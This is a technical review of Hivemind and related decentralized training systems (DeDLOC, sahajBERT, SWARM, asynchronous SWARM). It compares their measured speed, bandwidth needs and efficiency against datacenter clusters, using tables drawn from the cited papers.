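# Hivemind's decentralized training compared with datacenter clusters: measured speed, model sizes and limits

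## How Hivemind trains a model, and why slow connections matter

Hivemind is an open-source library for training one neural network on many computers connected only by the internet. It extends PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The Learning@home group around Max Ryabinin, a researcher at the Russian technology company Yandex and at HSE University, built it. The library's citation, Ryabinin, Borzunov and colleagues (2020), *Hivemind*, lists ten authors. According to GitPedia's *Hivemind*, the library is intended for training a single large model on hundreds of computers from universities, companies and volunteers, and its latest release, version 1.1.12, dates from January 2026.

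Companies usually train large models in datacenters, on thousands of identical processors with purpose-built cabling between them. Hivemind is for machines that differ in speed, are in different cities and may switch off without notice. On an early web page, its developers told anyone with a reliable, uniform and well-connected cluster to use another library, DeepSpeed, instead.

### How peers find one another

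The computers in a run, called peers, keep the list of peers themselves, without a central server. They store it in a distributed hash table, a directory of keys and values in which every peer holds a small part. Hivemind's version builds on Kademlia, the design BitTorrent uses for file sharing, and by default stores each entry on five peers so that losing one does not erase it. Each peer needs the addresses of only a few others. Both the number of addresses it stores and the number of requests in a lookup grow with the logarithm of the number of peers, which is about twenty for a million peers.

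To join, a new peer needs the address of one peer already in the network, through which it can reach the rest. At least one such entry point should have a public internet address and stay online. Each entry in the table expires after a set time unless its peer renews it, so a crashed peer's entries disappear automatically.

The table carries only small records. *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021) describes DeDLOC, a volunteer system built with Hivemind, in which peers use the table to count the examples they have processed, form groups for averaging and track progress. Peers send gradients and weights, which are much larger, to each other outside the table. This matters because lookups over the internet can take hundreds of milliseconds and sometimes seconds, according to Hivemind's guide.

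*Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020), the paper from which Hivemind grew, reports that searching such a table across three cloud regions took 317 ms with 100 nodes, 528 ms with 1,000 and 764 ms with 10,000. Each tenfold increase in nodes added a little over 200 ms, so search time grew roughly logarithmically. Hivemind's *Benchmarking* reports about 7 ms per lookup among 1,024 peers, but all of those peers ran on one machine with no network delay or failures, so that test measured only the software.

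### One training step

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training feeds it examples and measures the error of its output as a single number, the loss. A procedure called backpropagation then works out the gradient: for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. An optimizer moves each parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest case

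new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

One example gives a noisy gradient, so the optimizer uses the average over a batch of examples.

That average makes it possible to share the work. In data parallelism, every peer holds the whole model and computes a gradient on its own examples. If the peers then average their gradients, weighting each by the number of examples used to compute it, they get the gradient that one machine would have computed on the whole batch. This averaging operation is called all-reduce.

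Hivemind's default training step follows this scheme:

1. Each peer computes gradients at its own pace and adds them up, leaving the weights alone.
2. When the peers together reach a preset number of examples (4,096 in the documentation's sample code), they average their gradients.
3. Every peer applies the same update.
4. A peer that has fallen behind downloads the current weights and optimizer state from another.

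A slow computer processes fewer examples but doesn't delay the others as long as its connection is fast enough. In Hivemind's *Quick Start*, a computer that joins later starts with an untrained network and has to download the current state before it can contribute. By default, Hivemind cancels an averaging round that hangs for 60 seconds.

The preset batch size keeps the mathematics the same however many peers join. But if the number of peers doubles, they fill the batch in half the time and must average gradients twice as often, while each exchange gets no faster. Past a certain point, the run is exchanging gradients without pause, so new peers don't speed up training unless the batch grows too.

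Data parallelism also requires the whole model to fit on every peer. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by dividing the model's layers into consecutive stages and giving each peer one stage. The first peer computes its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second, and so on. Gradients then travel back along the same path. To keep all peers busy, the system splits a batch into small pieces and has several in progress at once. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses of the rigid form of this method: the slowest peer limits the speed of the whole pipeline, and one peer leaving stops it. Network delay also adds time to every pass. With four stages, each piece crosses three links forward and the same three back, so round trips of 100 ms add 0.3 seconds to its computing time.

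### What one exchange costs

A datacenter differs from a group of home computers mainly in the connections between processors. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) give speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between processors inside one server and tens of gigabytes per second (hundreds of Gb/s) between servers, with delays of a few microseconds. For volunteers' machines, they assume hundreds of Mb/s and round trips of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Ryabinin and Gusev had assumed 100 Mb/s in both directions, delays of 20 to 250 ms and the loss of one data packet in 300.

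Even 100 Mb/s may be too high an estimate for home connections, since many upload more slowly than they download. A NeurIPS (2020) reviewer of Ryabinin and Gusev's paper also doubted the assumed symmetrical 100 Mb/s, but admitted lacking data to support the doubt. The 330 contributors' machines in Avraham and colleagues' training run had faster connections, with a median download speed of 703 Mb/s and a median latency of 28 ms. But the organizers rejected machines with speeds under 200 Mb/s or latency over 80 ms, and more than a fifth of those in the run had datacenter GPUs, so they don't represent ordinary households.

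In an efficient all-reduce each peer takes charge of averaging one slice of the gradient. It sends the other slices of its own gradient to their owners, receives everyone's version of its slice, and sends the average back to all. Each peer therefore uploads nearly the whole gradient twice over. If P is the number of parameters, b the bits per parameter and W the bandwidth in bits per second, the time is roughly

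t ≈ 2 × P × b / W.

The table applies this to 32-bit numbers. The last column shows how long peers must compute between exchanges to keep waiting to at most a tenth of the run, assuming they stop computing while they exchange.

| Parameters | Exchange at 100 Mb/s | Exchange at 25 GB/s | Computing time needed per exchange at 100 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 11 seconds | 0.005 seconds | 1.6 minutes |
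| 1 billion | 11 minutes | 0.3 seconds | 1.6 hours |
| 8.6 billion | 92 minutes | 2.8 seconds | 14 hours |

These best-case figures assume that the link is fully used and no participant drops out. A faster connection reduces the time only in proportion to its speed. At 703 Mb/s in both directions, the largest model would still need 13 minutes per update, while datacenter runs often complete a step in less than a second.

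Peers can bring the figure down by exchanging data less often or by sending fewer bits. To exchange less often, they can use very large batches, which need careful tuning. They can also train alone for many steps and average afterwards, as in the later method DiLoCo, but the copies drift apart while they train alone. Sending 16-bit numbers halves the time and sending 8-bit numbers quarters it. Hivemind's developers consider 16 bits or even fewer usually safe for communication. Cruder compression saves more time but loses more information.

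A model can also use the same weights for several layers, which shrinks the gradient without changing the amount of computation. The Bengali language model sahajBERT, which volunteers trained with DeDLOC, has only 17 million parameters because it shares layers this way. Finally, peers can split the model so that each exchanges gradients only with others holding the same part. They then have to send activations to one another on every pass, a problem the SWARM system addresses.

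Any of these methods also benefits from overlapping the exchange with computing. Hivemind can average one batch's gradients in the background while the GPU (the graphics chip that does most of the arithmetic) works on the next, although the updates are then one round out of date. The overlap saves at most the time spent computing, so if an exchange takes 92 minutes and the computing takes two, the GPU still waits 90 minutes.

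### The Learning@home experiments

Ryabinin and Gusev started by splitting the model, but in a different way from a pipeline. They used mixture-of-experts layers, each of which contains many small networks, called experts, and a gating function that picks a few of them for each input. The layer's output is a weighted average of the chosen experts' outputs. Most experts aren't used for any given input, so the model can be very large without needing much computation per example. The experts can also run on different peers.

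The gating function cannot score a million scattered experts one by one, so the design places them on a grid and scores each row and column separately. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid requires 2,000 scores, and an expert's priority is the sum of its row and column scores. The peer then looks up the addresses of the highest-priority experts in the hash table. If one of them fails to respond, the peer leaves it out and rescales the remaining experts' weights to add up to one. Peers start each batch without waiting for the previous one to finish, so updates can arrive late, computed from parameters that have since changed. These updates seldom interfere with each other because two inputs mostly use different experts.

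Ryabinin and Gusev first tested speed. They ran a model of 224 blocks on four GPUs and inserted random artificial delays after each block. Learning@home's throughput stayed nearly level as the average delay approached 200 ms, while the throughput of ordinary model parallelism, in which each GPU holds some of the layers, fell quickly. They repeated the comparison on three rented machines with Tesla K80 GPUs in the western United States, the eastern United States and western Europe, with an average latency of 92 ms. With simple feed-forward blocks, Learning@home processed 300.8 examples per second and model parallelism processed 7.23. With Transformer blocks, the kind that language models use, the rates were 0.68 and 0.01.

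The ratios of about 40 and 70 owe much to the baseline, because model parallelism was never meant for such delays. A rate of 0.68 examples per second is also slow in absolute terms. One NeurIPS reviewer of the submitted version asked why Learning@home outperformed the baseline even with no delay, which suggests that the baseline was weak to begin with.

All the tests of learning used simulated networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the researchers compared a plain network with three mixtures of experts of different sizes, all needing equal computing per example. They delayed 64 workers by an average of one second per batch, and in another run made each expert ignore one request in ten. Long delays hurt every model, but they hurt the mixtures much less than the plain network, and the largest mixtures least. A small language model with 256 experts, trained on the WikiText-2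 text collection under one-second delays, showed a similar pattern, except that the 10% failure rate improved its result. Ryabinin and Gusev's explanation was that the dataset was small, and randomly missing experts kept the model from memorizing it.

The reviewers liked the idea but called the evaluation weak. One said that without a deployment it was nearly impossible to tell whether the approach would work. Later papers that Ryabinin co-wrote were also critical. In 2021, Diskin and colleagues wrote that the approach had "only been tested in simulated conditions". That is slightly too harsh, since the three cloud machines and the distances between them were real, though no volunteers' computers were used. But it is fair for everything the reviewed paper reports about learning.

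The SWARM paper adds that the method suits only specific architectures and needs at least 1 Gb/s. Ryabinin and Gusev had reported using 100 to 200 Mb/s in their own speed tests. The SWARM paper does not explain the difference, but it may be due to hardware, since a faster GPU produces more data to send each second than an old K80 does. If current GPUs do need 1 Gb/s, most of the homes the method was designed for cannot use it.

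### Three measures of success

Throughput, the number of examples or tokens (pieces of text) a system processes per second, doesn't account for how much hardware the system uses. Comparing hardware efficiency requires utilization, the share of time a processor spends computing. A hundred GPUs at 20% utilization do the work of twenty running constantly, while ten identical GPUs at 90% utilization do the work of nine. The larger group therefore has higher throughput, even though it uses its hardware much less efficiently. That may be acceptable when volunteers contribute idle machines, but it is a poor deal for anyone renting a hundred GPUs.

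High utilization can also be misleading. A peer in Learning@home computes each expert's output twice to save memory, so it spends part of its busy time repeating work. Avraham and colleagues found raw GPU utilization unreliable on contributors' machines because connection quality distorted it. They instead divided tokens per second by the total rated computing capacity of the pool's GPUs. By that measure, their run was 63% as efficient as a datacenter baseline.

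Neither throughput nor utilization measures how much the model learned. If a hundred peers each trained a private copy and never exchanged anything, both figures would be close to perfect, but the result would be a hundred mediocre models. The problem would show up in quality per unit of computing, such as the loss reached after a given number of FLOP. Frequent exchange tends to raise quality per unit of computing but lower throughput and utilization. The time a user waits for a given quality equals the number of examples needed divided by throughput, so a system with twice the throughput that needs three times the examples takes 50% longer. Ryabinin and Gusev measured throughput on one set of models and learning on another, and never timed how long a model took to reach a given quality over real connections.

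## Averaging gradients among volunteers: the DeDLOC measurements

In 2021 Diskin and colleagues timed complete training runs over slow connections, first on rented machines and then with volunteers. Their system, DeDLOC, follows Hivemind's default training step, with data parallelism and a large shared batch. It adds a method for deciding which peers do the averaging.

### Assigning the work

In an ordinary all-reduce every peer averages an equal slice of the gradient, so the slowest connection delays everyone. The older alternative is a parameter server, a single machine that collects all the gradients and sends back the average. It works well only if that machine has a very fast connection. DeDLOC picks one of these arrangements, or a mixture, by maximizing the number of training steps per second:

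steps per second = min( Σᵢ sᵢcᵢ / B , minᵢ Σⱼ gⱼᵢ / P )

The first term is the computing rate. Peer i processes sᵢ examples per second, cᵢ is 1 if it computes gradients and 0 if it only helps with averaging, and B is the number of examples in the shared batch. The second term is the averaging rate. Peer j returns its averaged slice to peer i at gⱼᵢ parameters per second, and P is the number of parameters in the model. The inner minimum is needed because a step ends only when the last peer has the whole average.

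Peers average the gradients from one batch while computing the next, so the slower of the two processes limits training speed. Suppose 16 peers each process 16 examples per second. They fill a batch of 4,096 in 16 seconds, but if averaging takes 22 seconds, the run makes one step every 22 seconds, and adding GPUs won't speed it up.

The plan must respect each peer's upload and download limits and the speed of each link between two peers. A peer also can't send out averages faster than the slowest contributor supplies gradients. Because yes-or-no variables make such problems slow to solve, Diskin and colleagues let cᵢ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into a linear program that computers can solve quickly. Each peer solved it about twice a minute, taking under 50 ms each time. All peers used the same deterministic solver so that they arrived at the same plan. A peer whose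 cᵢ is below 1 discards its own gradients and only averages.

Reassigning the work can cut the slowest contributor's exchange time by about half at best. Averages make up about half of a peer's uploads in an all-reduce, and the plan can have other peers send them instead. But a slow peer must still send its own gradient, unless it stops contributing gradients altogether.

### Averaging in small groups

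All-reduce also fails if one participant drops out partway through. Diskin and colleagues concluded from earlier runs with several hundred volunteers that most rounds would include at least one peer with network trouble. They used the method from *Moshpit SGD* (Ryabinin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2021), which replaces the single large average with several rounds of averaging in small groups.

Nine peers, for example, first average in three groups of three. They then regroup so that each new group has one member from each old group, and after the second round all nine hold the exact average. In general, n peers in groups of m need log n / log m rounds, so 1,024 peers in groups of 32 need two. Peers find their groups through the hash table, without a central machine. Each member of a group averages a differently numbered slice of the gradients and uses that number as its key for finding its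 next group, so groupmates go to different groups in the next round.

If a peer fails, only its group misses the round. The remaining copies then differ slightly, but later rounds even out the differences. However, two rounds send about twice as much data as one.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the method on 512 to 1,024 simulated peers, each holding a single number. With no failures, ordinary all-reduce was fastest. Once each peer had a 0.5% chance of failing in a round, all-reduce needed too many restarts to be practical. At that rate, the chance that all 512 peers get through a round is only about 8%, compared with 85% for a group of 32.

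"Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations" also reports training ALBERT-large, a language model with 18 million parameters, on 66 preemptible GPUs on three continents, with connections of 100 to 1,500 Mb/s. These GPUs trained the model 1.5 times as fast as one cloud machine with eight V100 datacenter GPUs, reached the same loss, and cost less per hour to rent. But they had almost three times the rated computing power, so they did only about half as much training per unit of that power, partly because the number of active machines varied between 30 and 66.

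In all of DeDLOC's own experiments, the best group size was the entire collaboration, because there were few participants and serious network failures were very rare. The experiments therefore provide no further evidence for group averaging.

### Controlled tests of slow connections

Diskin and colleagues first measured how long it took to average the gradients of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. They used eight servers with 1 Gb/s connections, 16 workstations with 200 Mb/s, and combinations of these. Each figure is the mean of 100 rounds.

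| Machines | All-reduce | Parameter server | DeDLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 at 1 Gb/s | 1.19 | 4.73 | 1.20 |
| 16 at 200 Mb/s | 5.3 | 39.6 | 5.3 |
| All 24 together | 5.69 | 14.1 | 2.96 |
| 16 at 200 Mb/s and one at 2.5 Gb/s | 5.3 | 3.22 | 3.18 |

The paper gives no unit for these figures, but they are almost certainly seconds, because ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters and exchanging gradients at 1 Gb/s should take 0.8 seconds with 16-bit numbers or 1.6 seconds with 32-bit ones. DeDLOC was no faster than all-reduce when all connections were equal. On the mixed fleet it was 1.9 times as fast, close to the limit of two.

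The next test measured whole training runs. Sixteen cloud machines, each with a T4 GPU (a cheaper datacenter model), trained ALBERT-large over 25 Gb/s connections. Diskin and colleagues then cut four of the connections to 200 Mb/s, eight to 100 Mb/s and four to 50 Mb/s. Training slowed to about 40% of its original speed.

Load balancing made the slow setup about 47% faster, bringing it to roughly 59% of the original speed. With four helper machines that had 1 Gb/s connections but no GPUs, training was more than 60% faster than in the slow setup, at about 64% of the original speed. Eight more GPU machines, which alternated between eight hours of training and eight hours off, raised the speed to 74% of the original.

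That last gain came from added hardware. Eight machines working half the time are equivalent to four more GPUs, or 20 in all, so each GPU did about 59% as much work as in the fast network. This is still a good result for connections that were on average more than 200 times slower, but it depends heavily on the choice of model. Diskin and colleagues picked ALBERT partly because its shared layers keep traffic low.

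### The sahajBERT run

In the volunteer test, 30 Bengali speakers and 10 other people trained an ALBERT-large model on Bengali text. They contributed 91 devices, mostly for short periods, and usually 15 to 35 were active at once. Diskin and colleagues list GPUs ranging from the old K80 to the V100. The organizers added 16 preemptible cloud T4s. The average volunteer device sent and received 6.95 GB per hour, or about 15 Mb/s, which many home connections can carry.

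The model, sahajBERT, converged in eight days, 1.8 times as fast as a baseline run on eight V100s. The loss curves of the two runs were virtually identical when plotted by training step. DeDLOC therefore met the requirement that the Learning@home experiments had not tested, which was to reach the same quality sooner over real connections.

It is less clear how much of the speed came from volunteers. Diskin and colleagues treat 16 T4s as roughly equal to eight V100s in their cost estimates. By that estimate, the organizers' cloud machines could have nearly matched the baseline by themselves if they ran without interruption, and the volunteers would have contributed less than half of the total.

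Diskin and colleagues used two tests to compare the result with XLM-R Large, a model for 100 languages trained on 500 datacenter GPUs. In the first test, a model finds names of people, places and organizations in text, and in the second it sorts news articles by category.

| Model | Parameters | Finding names (F1 score) | News categories (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | 17 million | 95.45 | 91.97 |
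| XLM-R Large | 560 million | 96.48 | 90.05 |
| sahajBERT-XL | 72.5 million | 96.59 | 92.91 |

These scores show that volunteers can make a useful model for a language that few companies serve, but not that tens of volunteers can replace 500 GPUs, because XLM-R Large also had to learn 99 other languages. The comparison also leaves out network traffic. A model with 560 million separate parameters has a gradient 33 times as large as sahajBERT's. If peers updated it equally often and with the same precision, each device would need about 500 Mb/s instead of 15.

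Fourteen volunteers later trained the larger sahajBERT-XL in 22 days, a job that Diskin and colleagues estimated would take eight V100s more than three months. Both times are for training that started from a partly trained copy of sahajBERT. The volunteers used free cloud TPUs (Google's AI processors) alongside GPUs. Training repeatedly diverged while the GPUs and TPUs used different 16-bit number formats, so the organizers had to switch the TPUs to slower 32-bit arithmetic.

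Volunteer hardware mainly saves the organizers money. Diskin and colleagues estimate that renting eight V100s costs $16,898 a month and renting 16 preemptible T4s costs $2,074, while the four helper machines needed for a comparable volunteer run cost $257. Each volunteer pays an estimated $9 to $30 a month for electricity and internet.

### A billion parameters, mostly shared

*Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a text-to-image model similar to OpenAI's DALL-E. The model had about 1.1 billion parameters counted layer by layer, but groups of layers shared their weights, so only roughly 140 million parameters were unique. Peers compressed most of the data they exchanged to 8 bits per number.

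Together these measures made the run feasible. At 100 Mb/s, exchanging 140 million 8-bit numbers takes about 22 seconds, while 1.1 billion 32-bit numbers would take nearly 12 minutes. The run completed about 80% of its 31,250 planned steps in two and a half months, or a little over four minutes per step. At that pace, the compressed exchange would take less than a tenth of each step.

Besides the organizers, 37 volunteers contributed for at least ten minutes each. The finished model drew realistic images for some prompts but got the shapes of objects wrong for others. Borzunov and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's small size. They report no datacenter baseline, so the run shows that volunteers could train such a model but not how efficiently.

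### An outside test across clouds and continents

Hivemind's developers took part in all of these experiments. *How Can We Train Deep Learning Models Across Clouds and Continents?* (Erben, Mayer and Jacobsen, 2024) provides an outside measurement. The researchers trained image and language models of 12 to 560 million parameters on rented machines, most with one GPU, and mostly used batches of 32,768 examples. They measured training speed in examples per second but did not measure how well the models learned.

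Erben and colleagues first measured the slowdown from the software itself by comparing ordinary PyTorch on one GPU with Hivemind on two. Before any averaging, each GPU under Hivemind ran at 48% to 78% of its speed under ordinary PyTorch. Averaging over a 3.3 Gb/s network reduced speed by a further 3% to 13%. In the worst case, the image model ConvNeXt-Large, two GPUs with Hivemind together did slightly less work than one GPU without it. They traced the loss to an inefficiency in how Hivemind adds up gradients, which a faster connection would not fix, and reported it to the maintainers.

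The study used the ratio of computing time to communication time to predict which models would benefit from more machines. If this ratio is r and communication time stays the same, doubling the number of GPUs multiplies speed by at most (r + 1) / (r/2 + 1). This limit is 1.83 for a ratio of 10 and 1.33 for a ratio of 1.

Erben and colleagues then placed eight T4s at increasing distances from one another. The image model in the table is ConvNeXt-Large, with 198 million parameters. The language model has 560 million parameters and the same design as XLM-R Large. Speedups are relative to one T4 running without Hivemind.

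| Location of the eight GPUs | Image model: speedup | Image model: ratio | Language model: speedup | Language model: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One US zone | 3.2 | 5.4 | 2.75 | 1.15 |
| US and Europe | 3.2 | 4.9 | 2.15 | 0.6 |
| Four continents | 3.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Distance between machines barely affected the image model, which computes for a long time between exchanges. The language model lost 41% of its speed when its machines were on four continents instead of in one zone. Moving two of four machines to another cloud provider's datacenters reduced speed by only 1% to 2%.

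Latency was part of the reason connections between continents carried only 70 to 210 Mb/s, compared with about 7 Gb/s within a zone. Hivemind used a single connection between each pair of peers, and the sender had to wait for acknowledgments. With round trips of about 300 ms, one such connection carried only 50 to 80 Mb/s, while 80 parallel connections between Europe and the United States reached up to 4 Gb/s. Similarly, in Avraham and colleagues' 2026 run, contributors' throughput fell as latency rose but did not improve with bandwidth above the required 200 Mb/s.

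Adding distant machines can slow a run down. One RTX 8000 GPU in Europe processed 432 examples per second when training the language model. Adding eight T4s in a European datacenter raised the speed to 557, but adding eight faster A10s in the United States instead reduced it to 224.

The cost comparison also depended on the model. For the image model, Erben and colleagues compared Hivemind with a rented server containing eight V100s, at prices from 2023:

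| Setup | Examples per second | Cost per million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Server with eight V100s | 413 | $4.24 |
| Eight separate A10s with Hivemind | 621 | $2.15 |
| Eight separate T4s with Hivemind | 262 | $1.77 |
| Four T4s in one server, ordinary PyTorch | 207 | $0.96 |

Hivemind was cheaper than the V100 server, and with A10s it was also faster. In the last row, twice as many T4s gave only 26% more speed and cost 84% more per example. For the language model, the A10s were 41% slower than the V100 server and 30% more expensive. Data traffic fees can raise the cost much further. At Google's prices, they would make up more than 90% of the bill for training the language model across four continents.

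These calculations assume that the cloud provider never takes a machine back. Erben and colleagues estimate that if machines are missing 5% of the time, training is about 5% slower, and that a replacement machine needs at most two averaging rounds to catch up. This slowdown is small if replacements are available, but the researchers struggled to rent even one preemptible machine during daylight hours.

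Large batches were essential to the speedups. When Erben and colleagues trained the speech-recognition model Whisper with its original batch size of 256, eight T4s gave no benefit over one. With a batch size of 1,024, the largest version that fit on a T4 achieved a speedup of 2.2, but they did not test whether the model learned equally well with the larger batch.

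## Splitting a model across machines: the SWARM and Petals measurements

Every DeDLOC peer had to hold the whole model and exchange gradients for all of it, so volunteers trained small models or ones with shared layers. SWARM, a later system built on Hivemind, combines data parallelism with pipeline parallelism. Several peers hold each stage of the model. They send activations to peers in the next stage and average gradients only with peers in their own stage.

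### Why larger layers wait less

Pipeline parallelism seems a poor choice for slow connections, because peers must send activations for every example. Ryabinin and colleagues argued in 2023 that large models escape much of this cost, through what they call the square-cube law. Multiplying two n × n matrices gives n² numbers, each the sum of n products, so it takes n³ multiplications. For a peer that computes the result and sends it on,

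computing / traffic ∝ n³ / n² = n.

Doubling n therefore doubles the computing done for each number sent.

Language models follow the same rule. A Transformer layer of width n has about 12n² weights and uses each of them once per token, but its output for each token is only n numbers. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, which is 16 times the width of the small language model BERT-base (768). A GPT-3 layer therefore sends 16 times as much data per token but does about 256 times as much computing.

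Ryabinin and colleagues measured the effect on V100 GPUs with 500 Mb/s connections. The table shows GPU utilization in percent. For the first three models, 12 GPUs held one layer each. "Xxlarge" layers have a width of 4,096. The last column shows the researchers' own design, which has the same width but puts three layers on each GPU and compresses activations to 8 bits.

| Added round-trip time | Base | Xxlarge | GPT-3-sized | SWARM's own design |
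|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0 | 32.1 | 82.1 | 89.5 |
| 10 ms | 11.8 | 28.9 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
| 50 ms | 4.88 | 20.1 | 70.3 | 79.5 |
| 100 ms | 2.78 | 14.9 | 60.2 | 71.5 |
| 200 ms | 1.53 | 10.1 | 48.5 | 59.2 |

Large layers also tolerate latency better, because the delay per message stays the same while the computation between messages grows. At 100 ms of latency, the base model lost 85% of its utilization, while a model with GPT-3-sized layers lost 27%. But that model had only 12 layers, compared with GPT-3's 96, and all the GPUs in the test were identical and reliable.

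The law applies only to activations. A gradient contains one number per weight, so its size grows with n², as does the computation for a fixed number of tokens. Making a model wider therefore doesn't reduce the communication needed to average gradients relative to computation, but using larger batches or averaging less often does.

In *DiLoCo-SWARM*, Senghaas (2025) tried averaging less often. He trained a 180-million-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs in one machine, arranged as two stages with four peers each. Averaging every 50 steps instead of every step barely changed the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text (30.15 against 30.22). Total traffic fell only moderately, because activations still had to be sent on every step. His analysis suggests that the savings would grow with model size, as gradients come to make up most of the traffic.

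### Working around slow and missing peers

SWARM chooses a route for each small batch, whereas in a conventional pipeline each peer always sends its results to the same next peer. Programs called trainers track the total time each peer has spent on their requests, and send each batch to the peer with the lowest total in the next stage. A peer that works twice as fast therefore gets twice as many batches. Nearby peers also get more work, since they respond sooner. If a peer fails to respond, the trainer stops using it until the peer renews its entry in the hash table, which happens every few minutes.

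Routing can't help if a whole stage is short of peers. Suppose 12 equally fast peers serve three stages, four in each, and two peers leave the same stage. The pipeline drops to half speed, although five-sixths of the machines remain. Moving one peer into the depleted stage raises it to three-quarters of full speed. SWARM rebalances this way at regular intervals: peers compare their queues of waiting work, and one from the least busy stage switches to the busiest and downloads that stage's current weights.

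Ryabinin and colleagues tested rebalancing in a simulation. They took a 32-hour record of how many T4 GPUs were active during their main training run, removed peers from randomly chosen stages, and averaged the results of ten simulations. The figures are percentages of the throughput that ideal rebalancing would achieve with the same machines.

| Rebalancing | All 32 hours | First hour | Last hour |
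|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7 | 99.0 | 45.4 |
| Every 300 seconds | 95.8 | 99.4 | 88.9 |
| Every 60 seconds | 97.6 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

The overall average of 82.7% understates the problem because, without rebalancing, the stages grew steadily more uneven. After little more than a day, the pipeline ran at less than half the possible speed, and a run of several weeks would leave much more time for the imbalance to grow. Training also slowed as the number of stages increased from 4 to 32, both with and without rebalancing, although rebalancing recovered part of the loss.

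### Comparison with GPipe and ZeRO-Offload

The researchers also compared SWARM with two methods designed for reliable clusters. GPipe is a conventional pipeline with fixed routes. In ZeRO-Offload, every machine processes the whole model, keeping data that doesn't fit on the GPU in the computer's ordinary memory and copying it over when needed. Sixteen V100 machines with 500 Mb/s connections processed 6,250 sequences of 512 tokens. The table gives the time this took in minutes, excluding gradient averaging. The added delay was 100 ms, plus or minus 50 ms.

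| Model | Added delay | SWARM | GPipe | ZeRO-Offload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-3-sized layers | No | 168.3 | 164.5 | 272.7 |
| Four GPT-3-sized layers | Yes | 186.7 | 218.4 | 272.7 |
| Four xxlarge layers | No | 44.2 | 40.1 | 33.8 |
| Four xxlarge layers | Yes | 48.2 | 108.8 | 33.8 |
| SWARM's own 48-layer model | No | 432.2 | 420.0 | 372.0 |
| SWARM's own 48-layer model | Yes | 452.9 | 602.1 | 372.0 |

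Without the delay, SWARM was 2% to 10% slower than GPipe. The delay slowed SWARM by 5% to 11%, while GPipe took 33% longer on the GPT-3-sized layers and 2.7 times as long on the xxlarge ones.

ZeRO-Offload outperformed SWARM on both smaller models, with or without the delay, because machines using ZeRO-Offload don't exchange activations. They took a few minutes longer to average gradients, but this wasn't enough to change the result. SWARM had a clear advantage over both other methods only for GPT-3-sized layers on a network with substantial delay. The test did not include machines failing or leaving, which SWARM can handle but a fixed pipeline cannot.

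### The run on 400 GPUs

In their main experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model on 400 preemptible T4s for about four weeks. As a baseline, they trained the same model for a similar time on 128 A100s, which are much faster datacenter GPUs, using ordinary data parallelism and offloading. The learning curves were similar, so splitting the model across unreliable machines did not noticeably harm learning.

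The model had three stages, each of which applied one set of layer weights 16 times. It therefore needed about as much computing as an ordinary model with 13 billion parameters, but it had only 1.01 billion in which to store what it learned.

In a separate test, the researchers compared the pipeline's throughput with a best case that ignored all network operations. They measured the 400 T4s, a group of 56 A100s, and the two groups together, each with shared layers and with ordinary ones.

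| GPUs and layers | Actual samples per second | Best case | Actual as share of best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4s, shared layers | 17.6 | 19.2 | 92% |
| A100s, shared layers | 16.9 | 25.5 | 66% |
| T4s, ordinary layers | 8.8 | 19.3 | 46% |
| A100s, ordinary layers | 8.0 | 25.1 | 32% |

With ordinary layers, both groups of GPUs ran at less than half their best-case speed. This doesn't support Ryabinin and colleagues' conclusion that their method achieves high performance "regardless of the architecture specifics". The best case is almost the same with and without sharing, so the extra loss without sharing must come from the network operations that the best case leaves out. A100s lose more speed than T4s because they finish computing sooner and then have to wait for data.

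Layer sharing also reduces the need to split the model. A model with a billion weights is small enough for ZeRO-Offload, which processed this 48-layer model faster than SWARM in the V100 test. Models with many separate weights need splitting more, but SWARM ran less efficiently on them. The square-cube law suggests that models with much wider layers would run more efficiently, though the researchers did not train one.

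Mixing fast and slow GPUs moderately reduced their total speed. Together the two groups processed 27.3 samples per second with shared layers and 13.4 with ordinary ones, about 80% of the sum of their separate speeds in both cases.

The paper's summary gives the network speed as "less than 200 Mb/s", which is hard to reconcile with its measurements. In the throughput test with shared layers, T4s in the middle stage sent 318 Mb/s and received 398 Mb/s. The researchers list these speeds as optimal and add about 100 Mb/s for averaging gradients, downloading training data and other tasks. A T4 on a 200 Mb/s connection could receive at most about half the data it can process. The summary and the measurements could both be correct if average traffic during the four-week run stayed under 200 Mb/s, but then the GPUs would have been idle much of the time, and the 92% would not apply to that run.

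All of these machines were rented from cloud providers. Like volunteers' computers, preemptible machines disappear with little notice, but they have datacenter connections. To keep a T4 fully busy, a volunteer would need to upload over 400 Mb/s, more than 25 times what the average sahajBERT device used.

### Updating without waiting

Peers in the same SWARM stage normally update their weights together, so fast peers wait for slow ones. In *Exploring Asynchronism in SWARM Parallelism*, Zuo, Avraham and colleagues (2025) removed part of this wait by having each peer update its own weights after every small batch and average them with the rest of its stage only periodically.

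As in Learning@home, gradients can then arrive after the weights have changed. Zuo and colleagues corrected for this with Nesterov momentum, which estimates the weights' future values from the direction of recent updates and computes the gradient at those values.

The researchers tested the method on 16 L4 GPUs, training a small language model with eight layers, each in its own stage. Compared with ordinary SWARM, the asynchronous version improved training time by 45.9% when peers averaged after every 64 examples, 32.6% at 128 and 23.4% at 256. The gain shrinks because larger batches leave fewer pauses to remove. *SWARM Parallel with Asynchronous Updates* (2025), published by Pluralis, the company where the researchers work, describes the system as "roughly twice as fast". Only the 64-example result fits that description, and slow connections usually call for large batches.

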